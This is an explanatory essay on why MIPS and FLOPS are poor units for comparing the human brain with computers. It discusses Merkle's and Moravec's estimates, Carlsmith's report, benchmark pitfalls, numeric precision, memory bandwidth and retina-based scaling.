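# Choosing a unit for comparing brains and computers: why MIPS and FLOPS fall short and what has been proposed instead

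## What a comparison between a brain and a computer needs from its unit

Since at least the 1950s, people who compare brains with computers have asked how fast a machine would have to run to match a human brain. Answering that requires a unit that applies to both. Computer speed is usually measured in MIPS, the millions of machine instructions a processor carries out per second, or FLOPS, the number of floating-point operations it performs per second (additions, multiplications and other arithmetic on numbers in a form like scientific notation). Neurons do not execute machine instructions or do floating-point arithmetic, so a brain's speed cannot be measured directly in either unit.

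Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox PARC, addressed the problem in a short newsletter article, *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He observed that people ask how many MIPS or megaflops (millions of FLOPS) an IBM PC or a Cray supercomputer can perform, and can ask a similar question about the brain. Neither unit seemed "quite appropriate" to him, and he proposed two others. One is synapse operations per second, where a synapse operation is one nerve impulse arriving at one junction between nerve cells, with its immediate effect on the receiving cell. The other is signal distance per second, which is the total distance that all the brain's nerve impulses can travel in a second. He got the idea of distance from chip design, where getting a signal from one logic gate to the next had become a major problem as gates got faster and smaller.

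A careless choice of unit can determine the conclusion regardless of how brains work. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated how much computation that implied. At 25 nanojoules per operation, his average for computers of the time, 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most published estimates for the brain. Sandberg could not tell what model of the brain the figure was based on. He remarked that anyone who assumes a number of operations per second and then calculates the energy required can get any answer they want.

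### The parts of the brain that the units count

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and one long extension, the axon, that carries signals away. The signal is a brief electrical pulse called a spike, nerve impulse or action potential. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and a spike travels down the axon. A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it sends per second.

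The axon splits into branches near its end, and these meet other neurons at synapses, usually on a dendrite. A spike that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and move the receiving neuron's voltage towards or away from its threshold. The size of this effect differs between synapses and changes with experience. One spike reaches many synapses and produces a synapse operation at each, so a count of synapse operations is thousands of times higher than a count of spikes in the same brain.

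Merkle's other unit is based on how a spike travels along an insulated axon. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty sheath with a gap about every millimetre. The bare membrane at these gaps, called nodes of Ranvier, regenerates the spike, which then jumps to the next node. Merkle treated one such jump as a basic step and named it the "Ranvier op", short for "Ranvier operation".

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, lists several brain signals besides spikes. They include chemicals that diffuse through whole groups of neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, and the electric fields that active neurons create around themselves. A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*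 (2020), explains that Carlsmith concentrates on signals because whatever happens inside a cell can affect a task only by changing what that cell sends to other cells. He offers as a guess that the lesser-known signals would add little to the computation needed for a model that already covers spikes and learning, since they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise, or to have a less obvious role in the brain's tasks. Every unit that counts only spikes depends on this guess.

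### From a count of events to a machine's figure

Nearly every estimate of the brain's speed has the same form. The estimator takes the number of parts, multiplies it by the number of events per part per second, and multiplies again by a conversion factor, the number of machine operations that one event is worth:

machine operations per second = parts × events per part per second × machine operations per event

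A hypothetical piece of nervous tissue with 2,000 synapses, each receiving 5 spikes per second, carries out 10,000 synapse operations per second. A computer needs 10,000 FLOPS to match it if one floating-point operation can reproduce a synapse operation, and a million FLOPS if it takes 100. Better microscopes and electrodes can improve the estimates of synapse count and spike rate, but they cannot determine on their own how many floating-point operations each synapse operation requires, because that depends on how much of the synapse's behavior someone wants to reproduce.

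Models of whole neurons vary widely in how much computation they need. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the membrane, takes about 1,200 floating-point operations per simulated millisecond. Sandberg compares it with a simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich that takes 13, and suggests that the simpler model may be enough to get the behaviour right.

Carlsmith lists nine estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, that multiply synapses by firing rate in this way. They range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he attributes most of the spread to different synapse counts and firing rates. The method's popularity is weak evidence for it, because if the basic approach is wrong, none of the nine is a good guide. The conversion factor is easy to miss because an author can set it to one without saying so, report "operations" or "calculations", and leave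 the reader to assume that these are the same as a computer's operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) is more open about this step. It follows reviews that count synaptic events as floating-point operations, but notes that the literature uses "operations" loosely and presents its brain-equivalent as a deliberately rough measure.

### Capacity, use and requirement

A figure in operations per second can describe the most a system could do (its capacity), what it does (its use), or what a task needs from any system that performs it (the requirement). Suppose a graphics processor is rated at 100 trillion FLOPS. It might perform 20 trillion when running a badly written program, and a better program might get the same result in the same time with 1 trillion. These figures all describe the same chip and the same job, but the largest is 100 times the smallest.

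Limited energy keeps the brain's activity well below what its parts could do if they all worked at full capacity. Sandberg calculates from measurements of brain metabolism that an average above 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the brain normally does, and that the brain has too little energy to fire more than about 1% of its neurons at the same time. An estimate that gives every neuron 100 spikes per second therefore describes an organ that would use far more energy than a real brain. Machines have a similar gap between capacity and use. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), which forecasts how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist in the coming decades, considers adding up the basic computations that such systems perform, and points out that the total would depend heavily on how busy one assumes they are.

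The gap between what a brain uses and what a task requires can be even larger. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. Billions of the person's neurons fire during that hour, but their activity doesn't show how little work sorting needs. There may be exceptions. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks by methods close to the most efficient possible, and to use most of its resources in doing so. If such tasks exist, what the brain uses for them would be a fair guide to what they require. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

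Merkle's article combines three different quantities into a single range of "operations" per second. His energy calculation gives the maximum rate that the brain's power supply could support. His synapse count uses an average firing rate, so it estimates the rate at which the brain actually operates. His estimate from the retina starts from the arithmetic that a known visual computation requires. The figures fall within a few orders of magnitude of one another, but a maximum rate, an actual rate and the requirements of a task have no particular reason to coincide. Their rough agreement therefore supports the range less than repeated measurements of one quantity would.

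Readers also confuse these quantities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes Carlsmith as estimating the FLOPS "being performed in a human brain", which would be a measure of use. Carlsmith was estimating the requirement, or more exactly a number of FLOPS that would be enough for a computer to do what the brain can do. He writes that his estimates do not depend on the brain performing anything like a floating-point operation.

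### What "equivalent" could mean

Carlsmith explains his question by imagining someone who wants to build a brick bridge across the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. They have only an old bridge to study. If it is brick, they can count the bricks and learn that this number is enough, but not whether fewer would do. If it is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. But Carlsmith thinks it is ill-posed to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to unless the person asking says what they want to know.

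The same goes for "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" (FLOP/s is his spelling of FLOPS). He sorts what people might mean by it into four groups:

1. The FLOPS a computer needs to perform the brain's tasks, by any method at all.
2. The FLOPS it needs to perform them in a way that resembles the brain's own.
3. The FLOPS it needs to perform them with a system that people could actually arrive at through training and engineering.
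4. Some other analogy with the computers that people build.

None of these meanings yields a definite number. If any method will do, the answer is a theoretical minimum, and studying one working example shows only that a certain amount is enough. If the method has to resemble the brain's, the answer depends on how closely, and Carlsmith found no principled way to decide that. He illustrates the problem with the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, running the video game Donkey Kong. A copy that plays "the way the MOS 6502 does it" might have to reproduce every transistor, or only the logic gates, or it might even be allowed to do addition with different circuits. Each standard requires a different number of FLOPS, and the ambiguity remains even though engineers understand this chip completely. Limiting the comparison to systems that people could arrive at raises the question of what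 training can produce. Carlsmith suggests that further analogies with computers either reduce to one of the first two meanings or raise new questions.

He just asks what number would be big enough. That question is easier to answer, but the answer is only an upper bound on the requirement.

### Four checks for a unit

No unit removes these ambiguities, but some units add to them, and four checks help to tell which:

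1. Counting: a stated procedure gives a number for the brain and a number for the machine.
2. Same work: one unit stands for the same amount of work in both.
3. Scarcity: the unit tracks the resource that runs out first.
4. Performance: more of the unit goes with better performance.

Counting a unit in a brain always involves extrapolation, because instruments record spikes from a limited number of neurons at once. A procedure therefore has to specify which sample it starts from and how it scales up. With machines, the difficulty is more often in defining the unit. A unit from biology, such as the synapse operation, needs a rule for what counts as one on a chip that has no synapses.

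Sandberg admits to "apples-to-oranges" comparisons in his own survey, because one processor operation may or may not do the same work as one floating-point operation. He adds that this may not matter much among order-of-magnitude estimates. That seems too relaxed, since the two neuron models he cites differ by a factor of more than 90 in the computation they require. One good way to test a definition of the brain's FLOPS is to apply it to a machine with a known rating. Carlsmith, following a suggestion by Christiano, asks whether such a definition would give the right figure for a V100, a graphics processor rated at about 10¹⁴ FLOPS. A definition based on simulating every transistor gives a far higher figure. A definition that starts from the brain's smallest working parts may well inflate the brain's figure in the same way.

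A unit should measure a scarce resource, which is the test Merkle had in mind when he proposed measuring distance. A machine can have plenty of one resource and still stall because it lacks another. When Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic strengths, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A FLOPS rating for his computer would not have revealed the problem. Carlsmith, who uses FLOPS throughout, concedes that arithmetic units sit idle when they can't get the data they need in time.

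A unit can meet all of these requirements and still have little to do with performance. During an epileptic seizure, large numbers of neurons fire together, and the person may be unable to do anything. Thomas Donaldson, who had read Merkle's paper on a cryonics mailing list, raised the worry in a more general form in 1989 when he asked what such a number signified. A computer designed for one problem will do better on that problem than a computer of similar complexity designed for another, so a score on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

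In a newsgroup posting, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), Merkle accepted the point about benchmarks but thought it largely irrelevant. He argued that the brain's performance on a task is a lower bound on what a device designed for that task can achieve, so such a device with a million times the brain's raw capacity would do the task a million times faster, or do a million instances at once. This works for two machines with the same kind of parts, as in Merkle's own illustration, where one machine has a million times as many gates, each a million times faster, and its designers may copy the other's design. But a brain and a chip have different parts, so "a million times the raw capacity" has no definite meaning until someone defines a unit that stands for the same work in both. Copying the brain's design also requires engineers to know it. Merkle expected them to learn it in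 time, but until they do, Donaldson's objection still has considerable force.

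## What MIPS and FLOPS measure, and why they do not carry over to the brain

The amount of work that one MIPS represents varies even among ordinary computers. An instruction is one step of a program in the form that a processor's circuits accept, and the processor's designers decide how much each instruction does. Suppose a program has to add two numbers from memory and store the sum there. Some processors can do this with a single instruction. Others, whose instructions are simpler, need four: two to fetch the numbers, one to add them and one to store the result. If both processors take the same time, the second has four times the MIPS.

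A manufacturer can also pick the instructions. "Peak MIPS" is the rate a processor reaches on whatever mix of instructions it runs fastest, even if that mix would be useless as a program. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computer-architecture textbook, describes how peak figures misled buyers of the Intel i860. The chip, announced in February 1989, could do two floating-point operations and one integer operation per clock tick. At the planned 50 million ticks per second, its peaks were 100 megaflops and 150 million operations of all kinds per second. A computer with a rival chip, the R3000, had peaks of about 16 megaflops and 33 million operations per second. These figures suggested that the Intel machine was more than five times as fast. When testers obtained both machines in early 1991, the i860's clock was somewhat slower than planned, and the R3000 machine was about 15%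 faster on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard suite of programs.

### MIPS as a multiple of one old computer

Engineers tried to rescue the unit by timing each new computer against an agreed reference machine on the same program:

relative MIPS = (time on the reference machine ÷ time on the new machine) × rating of the reference machine

In the 1980s, the usual reference for MIPS was the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its agreed rating was 1 MIPS because it kept pace with an IBM computer that supposedly ran at that speed. People believed the figure for four years, until Joel Emer of DEC measured a VAX shared by many users and found that it carried out only half a million instructions per second. The scale didn't change, so when later VAXes reached 3 million instructions per second, people called them 6-MIPS computers because they ran six times as fast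 as the original. A MIPS figure from that decade therefore often means "times as fast as a VAX-11/780" rather than a count of instructions. MIPS still had this ambiguity when Merkle rejected it as a unit for the brain in 1989.

A computer's speed relative to a VAX depends on the program used to compare them. Many manufacturers used Dhrystone, a short artificial test by Reinhold Weicker. A VAX-11/780 runs the test's main loop 1,757 times per second, so a machine that runs it 17,570 times per second is rated at 10 "Dhrystone MIPS". Aburto (1993), in *Dhrystone 2.1 and 1.1 MIPS Results*, collected such ratings from users of many computers. He listed ratings from two versions of the test side by side to show how much more a compiler (the software that turns a program into instructions) could speed up the older one. At Weicker's request, he also warned against relying on the older version's numbers.

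The newer version had problems too. Dhrystone spends much of its time handling strings of text, and Texas Instruments' *Dhrystone* notes that manufacturers could raise their scores by tweaking a few critical routines. According to *Meaningful Indicators of System Performance*, the program also fits in a small cache, the fast memory close to the processor, so the score doesn't measure how quickly a machine can reach its main memory.

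MIPS Computer Systems, a chip maker that shared its name with the unit, was fairly candid about how much a rating depended on the choice of tests and software. In a 1987 performance brief, it reported that its M/1000 computer ran 13 to 14 times as fast as a VAX on two popular small tests, one of them Dhrystone, but it rated the machine at 10 mips because it trusted large real programs more. A year later, the company wrote that it could rate a newer model at 17 to 19 mips just by choosing different VAX software for the comparison. It chose not to, but it advised readers to treat the computer as a 19-mips machine when comparing it with rivals that had Dhrystone ratings.

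These distortions are mostly around a factor of two, and about six for the i860. Published estimates for the brain span five orders of magnitude, so errors of this size hardly matter there. The bigger problem is that relative MIPS requires both machines to run the same program, and a brain cannot run Dhrystone. The roboticist Hans Moravec kept the unit by choosing a task that brains and computers both perform. Without a shared task, a brain cannot be rated in relative MIPS, and it cannot be rated in literal MIPS because it has no instructions to count.

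### Peak speed, sustained speed and precision

The supercomputer industry that developed in the 1970s and 1980s sold machines for programs full of floating-point arithmetic. MIPS was a poor measure of performance on such programs, so the industry began to count floating-point operations. FLOPS is a better unit in one respect, because multiplying two numbers in a given format is the same operation on every machine, whatever instructions the machine uses.

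A peak rating in FLOPS is a calculation that nobody has to check by running a program. For example, LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has 13,789,440 processor cores, each with a clock that ticks 1.55 billion times per second. Each core is counted as performing 128 floating-point operations per tick. Multiplying these three numbers gives the machine's official peak of 2,736 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOPS).

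Sustained speed is measured by running a test program. TOP500, which has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993, uses High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's June *Highlights* (2026) reports that LineShine entered the list in first place with 2,198 petaflops, about 80% of its peak. El Capitan, which has a slightly higher peak, sustained 64% of it and came second.

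Precision makes a much bigger difference than the gap between peak and sustained speed. A digital machine's precision is the number of bits it uses to represent a number. A 64-bit number has room for about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Circuits for short numbers are smaller and need less data, so a chip can do far more short operations per second. NVIDIA lists these ratings for Rubin, its current graphics processor for AI work:

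| Number format | Trillion FLOPS | Multiple of the 64-bit rating |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 33 | 1 |
| 32-bit | 130 | 4 |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 121 |
| 8-bit and 6-bit | 17,500 | 530 |
| 4-bit | 35,000 | 1,061 |

NVIDIA also advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit FLOPS for running finished AI models, but this figure assumes that many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Shorter numbers explain only part of the thousandfold range. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* reproduces an earlier version of the table, which had a second 64-bit rating of 200 trillion FLOPS for multiplying matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). The lower 4-bit rating is only 175 times that figure. However, the chip's two 64-bit ratings differ by a factor of six, which is another reason to doubt the unit.

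A brain estimate in FLOPS has the same problem if it doesn't state the precision. Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOPS would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. Reaching that figure would take 30 Rubin processors at 64 bits, going by the lower rating, while a single processor at 4 bits would have the capacity for 35 brains.

Precision can also change which machine ranks higher. TOP500 publishes results for a variant of HPL that does much of the work with numbers shorter than 64 bits and then recovers 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops on it (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOPS), 9.6 times its ordinary result. LineShine scores only 3.6 times its ordinary result and drops to fourth place. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes this mainly to LineShine's design, which uses only general-purpose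 processors and no accelerators specialised for low-precision work.

National totals can cause the same confusion. Global Times (2026), in *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world*, cites an official at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology who put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September. That is more than 130 times the combined 19.57 exaflops of all 500 machines on the November TOP500 list, but as Global Times points out, the two figures use different measures, and the list counts only 64-bit arithmetic.

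FLOPS also leaves out arithmetic that isn't floating-point. Many neural networks run well on integers, and a chip that uses only integers performs zero FLOPS while producing much the same answers as a floating-point chip.

### When the data cannot keep up

A processor can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it. In HPL, nearly every entry in the table of equations is non-zero, and the program can fetch a block of numbers once and use it in many multiplications. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, which is how LineShine sustains 80% of its peak.

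Many scientific programs work differently. In a simulation of heat spreading through a metal block, the temperature at each point depends only on its near neighbours, so the table of equations is almost all zeros. For each number it fetches, the program does just one multiplication and one addition. Heroux and Dongarra argued in 2013 that HPL was becoming "increasingly unreliable" as a performance measure for a growing set of applications, and introduced a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), whose patterns of calculation and data access are closer to those of such applications. The HPCG Benchmark project describes it as a complement to HPL, and accepts that HPL still represents some important programs.

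LineShine leads this ranking too, with 22.00 petaflops. That is 1% of its HPL score. It is the same machine, doing the same kind of 64-bit operation, and it does a hundred times fewer of them per second because the data arrive too slowly. Fugaku, an older Japanese supercomputer, reaches 16.00 petaflops on HPCG, or 3.6% of its HPL score. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku by HPL and only 1.4 times as fast by HPCG. TOP500 (2026) reported no changes among the ten leading systems in November, and LineShine kept both scores. (Graph500, another supercomputer ranking, leaves arithmetic out and counts how many links of a large graph a machine can follow per second.)

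A neural network can run into the same limit on a single chip, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. A network consists of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another, and using it takes two operations, one to multiply the weight by the incoming signal and one to add the product to a running total. Suppose that each weight takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, and that the network uses each weight once per step. The weights sit in the chip's main memory, because there are too many to keep beside the arithmetic units. Rubin's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move between memory and arithmetic units per second, is 19.2 trillion bytes. Therefore:

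19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second ÷ 2 bytes per weight = 9.6 × 10¹² weights per second

9.6 × 10¹² weights per second × 2 operations per weight = 1.92 × 10¹³ FLOPS

The chip's 16-bit peak is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, so this network can use less than half a percent of it. A new version with ten times the peak and the same memory would run the network no faster. Shorter weights do make it faster, because the chip can read more of them per second through the same connection. With 4-bit weights it reads four times as many and reaches 7.7 × 10¹³ FLOPS. But its 4-bit peak is nearly nine times its 16-bit peak, so the share it can use falls to about a fifth of a percent.

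To reach the 16-bit peak, the chip would have to use each weight about 208 times per fetch. AI companies get closer to this by processing many requests together, so that they share each fetch. This increases total output without making any single request faster. It is less useful for imitating a brain, because two hundred copies of one simulated brain could share weights only until each copy began learning from its own experience. The chip would then have to fetch a separate set for each copy.

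A synapse resembles the network that uses each weight once. It applies its strength to a spike and then does nothing until the next one, which is typically a good fraction of a second away at the average rates that Sandberg considers sustainable. The synapse stores its strength where it uses it, so the brain never has to fetch it. A conventional computer has to fetch the number from memory for each spike, do a few operations and then make room for the next number. It does its arithmetic in a small number of very fast units and moves the data to them, while the brain computes in vastly more places, each of them slow and mostly idle.

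Adam Marblestone, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, made a similar point to Carlsmith. He said that the brain keeps long-term memory and computing together, and that a standard computer architecture might add considerable overhead. So a chip's peak FLOPS will often overstate how much of a brain it could simulate, by a factor that can't be determined from the rating.

### Clocks, numbers and noise

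The peak ratings for the i860 and LineShine both come from multiplying operations per clock tick by ticks per second. A chip has a well-defined peak because its clock ticks at the same speed regardless of workload. The brain has no common clock. Neurons fire at irregular moments, and some fire hundreds of times as often as others. An estimator can replace the clock rate with an average firing rate, but that measures how active the brain was at the time, not its peak.

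The brain doesn't contain floating-point numbers either. A spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount, but the cell doesn't split that amount into significant digits and an exponent. The voltage is analog, so it can take any value within a range, and random fluctuations make it less precise.

Carlsmith acknowledges these differences and several others, including that the brain is massively parallel and partly random. He doesn't think they undermine his estimates, which concern only how many FLOPS would be enough. This seems right, since a computer can represent a blurred voltage with a number and can add random fluctuations if they turn out to matter. But the differences leave open how many FLOPS it takes to match a given brain process, and for analog signals that number depends on precision.

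We measure the precision of an analog signal by its signal-to-noise ratio, because the signal has no bits. If a current can range over 16 times the size of its random fluctuations, a circuit can tell about 16 levels apart, the same number that 4 bits can represent. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, found that analog computation is more efficient at low precision and digital at high precision.

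The reason is that analog and digital circuits gain precision in different ways. An analog circuit can add two currents by joining two wires, without any switches. To gain a bit of precision, however, it has to halve the noise relative to the signal. If the noise is random, averaging four readings halves it, so each extra bit takes four times as many readings. A digital circuit needs a chain of small adders, one for each bit, and each adder takes a couple of dozen transistors. That is a lot of hardware for a crude sum, but an extra bit only takes one more adder.

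Made-up numbers can show where the advantage switches between analog and digital addition. Suppose an analog addition uses 4 units of resources for the first bit and four times as much for each further bit, while a digital addition uses 1,000 units per bit.

| Precision of the sum | Analog cost | Digital cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 64 | 3,000 |
| 6 bits | 4,096 | 6,000 |
| 7 bits | 16,384 | 7,000 |
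| 10 bits | 1,048,576 | 10,000 |

At 3 bits of precision, the analog circuit uses 1/47 as much energy as the digital one, but at 10 bits it uses about 100 times as much. Different energy figures would move the crossing point but not remove it, because the analog circuit's energy use quadruples with each added bit, while the digital circuit's rises by a fixed amount.

How many FLOPS an analog addition is worth therefore depends on how much precision the neuron needs. If it needs its inputs summed to only 3 bits, a 4-bit operation is enough, and counting a 64-bit operation instead inflates the brain's figure by the ratio of the chip's 4-bit speed to its 64-bit speed. On Rubin, by the ratings above, that ratio could be 175 or 1,061. If the neuron needs 10 bits, the brain uses a lot of resources to reach a precision that a digital chip reaches with almost no extra resources, and counting operations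 makes the chip's task look harder than it is. Which case applies depends on how much error the brain's tasks tolerate, and for most of the brain neuroscientists don't know what task a given circuit performs.

Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient machine would mix analog and digital computation and spread the information over many wires, each with a modest signal-to-noise ratio. He thinks it likely that the brain works this way and that this is an important reason it needs only 12 watts. The anatomy fits this view. Inputs from many synapses add up as voltages on the dendrites, which is analog addition, and then the neuron either fires or doesn't, which discards small errors in the sum much as a digital circuit would. But Sarpeshkar is extrapolating from the efficiency of electronic circuits to the brain, as his subtitle acknowledges. His argument gives a good reason to expect low-precision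 signals in the brain, but finding out how precise they are requires measurement.

### What FLOPS is good for

FLOPS is still a reasonable unit for comparing similar machines that do similar work. Even the ratio between HPCG and HPL scores is fairly consistent across most of the leading supercomputers. Of the top ten machines on the June HPCG list, eight score between about 0.55% and 1.3% of their HPL result, so taking 1% of a machine's HPL score usually predicts its HPCG score to within a factor of two. Fugaku is the largest exception, which would matter to a buyer who runs that kind of program, but a forecaster who works in orders of magnitude could ignore it. The prediction works because these machines have broadly similar designs, with similar proportions of arithmetic to memory. A brain does not share that design, so this ratio is no guide to what its figure should be multiplied by.

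Carlsmith chose FLOPS mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed estimates of the brain's requirements in that unit for her forecast of when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system. Open Philanthropy had also started its own inquiry with FLOPS. Using a single unit kept an already broad project manageable, and the growing supply of FLOPS had been a key contributor to recent progress in AI.

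Floating-point operations suit Cotra's purpose, forecasting the cost of training an AI system, better than they suit the brain. Training means running the system a huge number of times and adjusting its weights. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ floating-point operations to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training usually processes many examples together, so the chip uses each weight many times for each time it reads it from memory, and arithmetic speed comes much closer to being the limit. A forecaster can then estimate the cost of a training run from its total floating-point operations. The forecaster uses the brain's figure to guess how large the model has to be, and memory bandwidth matters less than it would for running one simulated brain in real time.

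To isolate FLOPS, Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied, with no significant overheads. He also rules out unlimited memory, which would let a computer look up the answer to every possible question in a giant table and do almost no calculation. He calls the focus on FLOPS a key limitation and warns readers not to infer from his estimates which actual computers could match a person.

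That warning is easy to overlook because his estimates and the chips' ratings are in the same unit, so it is natural to divide one by the other. Going by peak 16-bit speed, a quarter of one Rubin processor would supply the 10¹⁵ FLOPS that he thinks is probably enough. If the software used each 16-bit weight only once each time it was read from memory, as in the example above, 52 Rubin processors would be needed.

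## Keeping MIPS or FLOPS by measuring a task the brain performs

A forecaster can keep MIPS or FLOPS by applying them only to the machine. The forecaster picks a part of the brain that does something engineers know how to program, counts the operations per second that the program needs to keep pace with it, and scales up:

operations per second for the whole brain = operations per second for the program × (size of the brain ÷ size of the part)

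Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It avoids the question of how many floating-point operations equal one synapse operation, because the program doesn't have to contain anything like a synapse. But the forecaster has to judge whether the program does what the tissue does, and whether to measure the tissue's size by mass, neurons or synapses.

### The retina estimates of Moravec and Merkle

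Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, applied the method to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot-vision programs perform similar operations. It has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells respond to the image, three kinds of intermediate cells combine their signals, and about a million ganglion cells send the results to the brain along the optic nerve.

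Each ganglion cell responds to a small patch of the image. In Moravec's account, it signals differences in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (motion). To detect an edge, the retina compares the middle of a patch with its surroundings, which neuroscientists call a centre-surround operation. The response is weak for an evenly lit wall and strong at the wall's edge. A program can make the same comparison by adding the brightness values of the points in the middle and subtracting those of the points around them. For a patch of 100 points, that takes about 100 additions and subtractions.

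Moravec's own figure, from robot vision, was about 100 computer instructions for each edge or motion detection. He took the retina to process about ten images per second, roughly the rate above which people can no longer tell separate images apart. Therefore:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's. Matching the whole brain would then take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

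This total allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions per second. Izhikevich's simplified neuron model needs 13,000 floating-point operations to simulate one second, and Moravec conceded that 1,000 instructions were probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons. If many of those neurons carry the same signal to protect it from noise, a program can calculate the signal once. The functional method can therefore give a much lower figure than a simulation of every cell, and both figures can be correct.

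Moravec checked his total against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to process moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. A guess of 1/300 would have implied a brain of about a billion MIPS, and a guess of 1/3 about 10 million.

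Merkle had made his own retina estimate nine years earlier, citing Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He counted analog additions instead of instructions. He assumed that a centre-surround operation takes about 100 additions and that the retina repeats it about 100 times per second. Each ganglion cell's output then takes 10,000 additions per second, and the optic nerve has a million fibres, so the total is 10¹⁰. He used figures of 10⁸ neurons for the retina and 10¹⁰ to 10¹² for the brain from his sources, so he multiplied the retina's total by 100 to 10,000 and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain.

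Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's estimate. But both used the same tissue, the same kind of operation and nearly the same amount of computation per operation, so their agreement adds little support for either estimate. Their main disagreement about the retina itself is over its speed. Carlsmith points out that Moravec knew people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, which suggests that his rate of ten images per second is too slow. Merkle's rate may be too fast, but by at most a factor of ten.

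### What to multiply by

The multiplier is a bigger problem, and Moravec changed it between estimates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up the retina's 10⁹ operations per second by neuron count and got 10¹³ for the brain. For his next book he scaled the same retina figure by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

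Recomputing the total with other multipliers moves it further:

| Scaling by | Brain ÷ retina | Total from Moravec's 10⁹ | Total from Merkle's 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Mass | 4,000 to 75,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 7.5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ to 7.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Synapse count | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |

Most of the ratios are Carlsmith's. The neuron ratio depends on whether the circuit includes the retina's light-sensitive cells, which are most of its neurons. The range for mass comes from a basic disagreement about anatomy. Moravec, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, gives the retina 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, while Sarpeshkar gives the whole retina 0.4 grams. They also use different areas for the retina, less than one square centimetre for Moravec and 25 for Sarpeshkar. The synapse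 ratio relies on Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith couldn't tell where Sarpeshkar had got it.

With Moravec's figure for the retina held fixed, the total ranges from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ depending on the multiplier. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, Sandberg argued for using neuron count because the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to be compared by volume. Moravec replied that evolution can produce either two small neurons or one large one with the same energy and materials, so the number of neurons is a poor measure of how much work a piece of tissue does.

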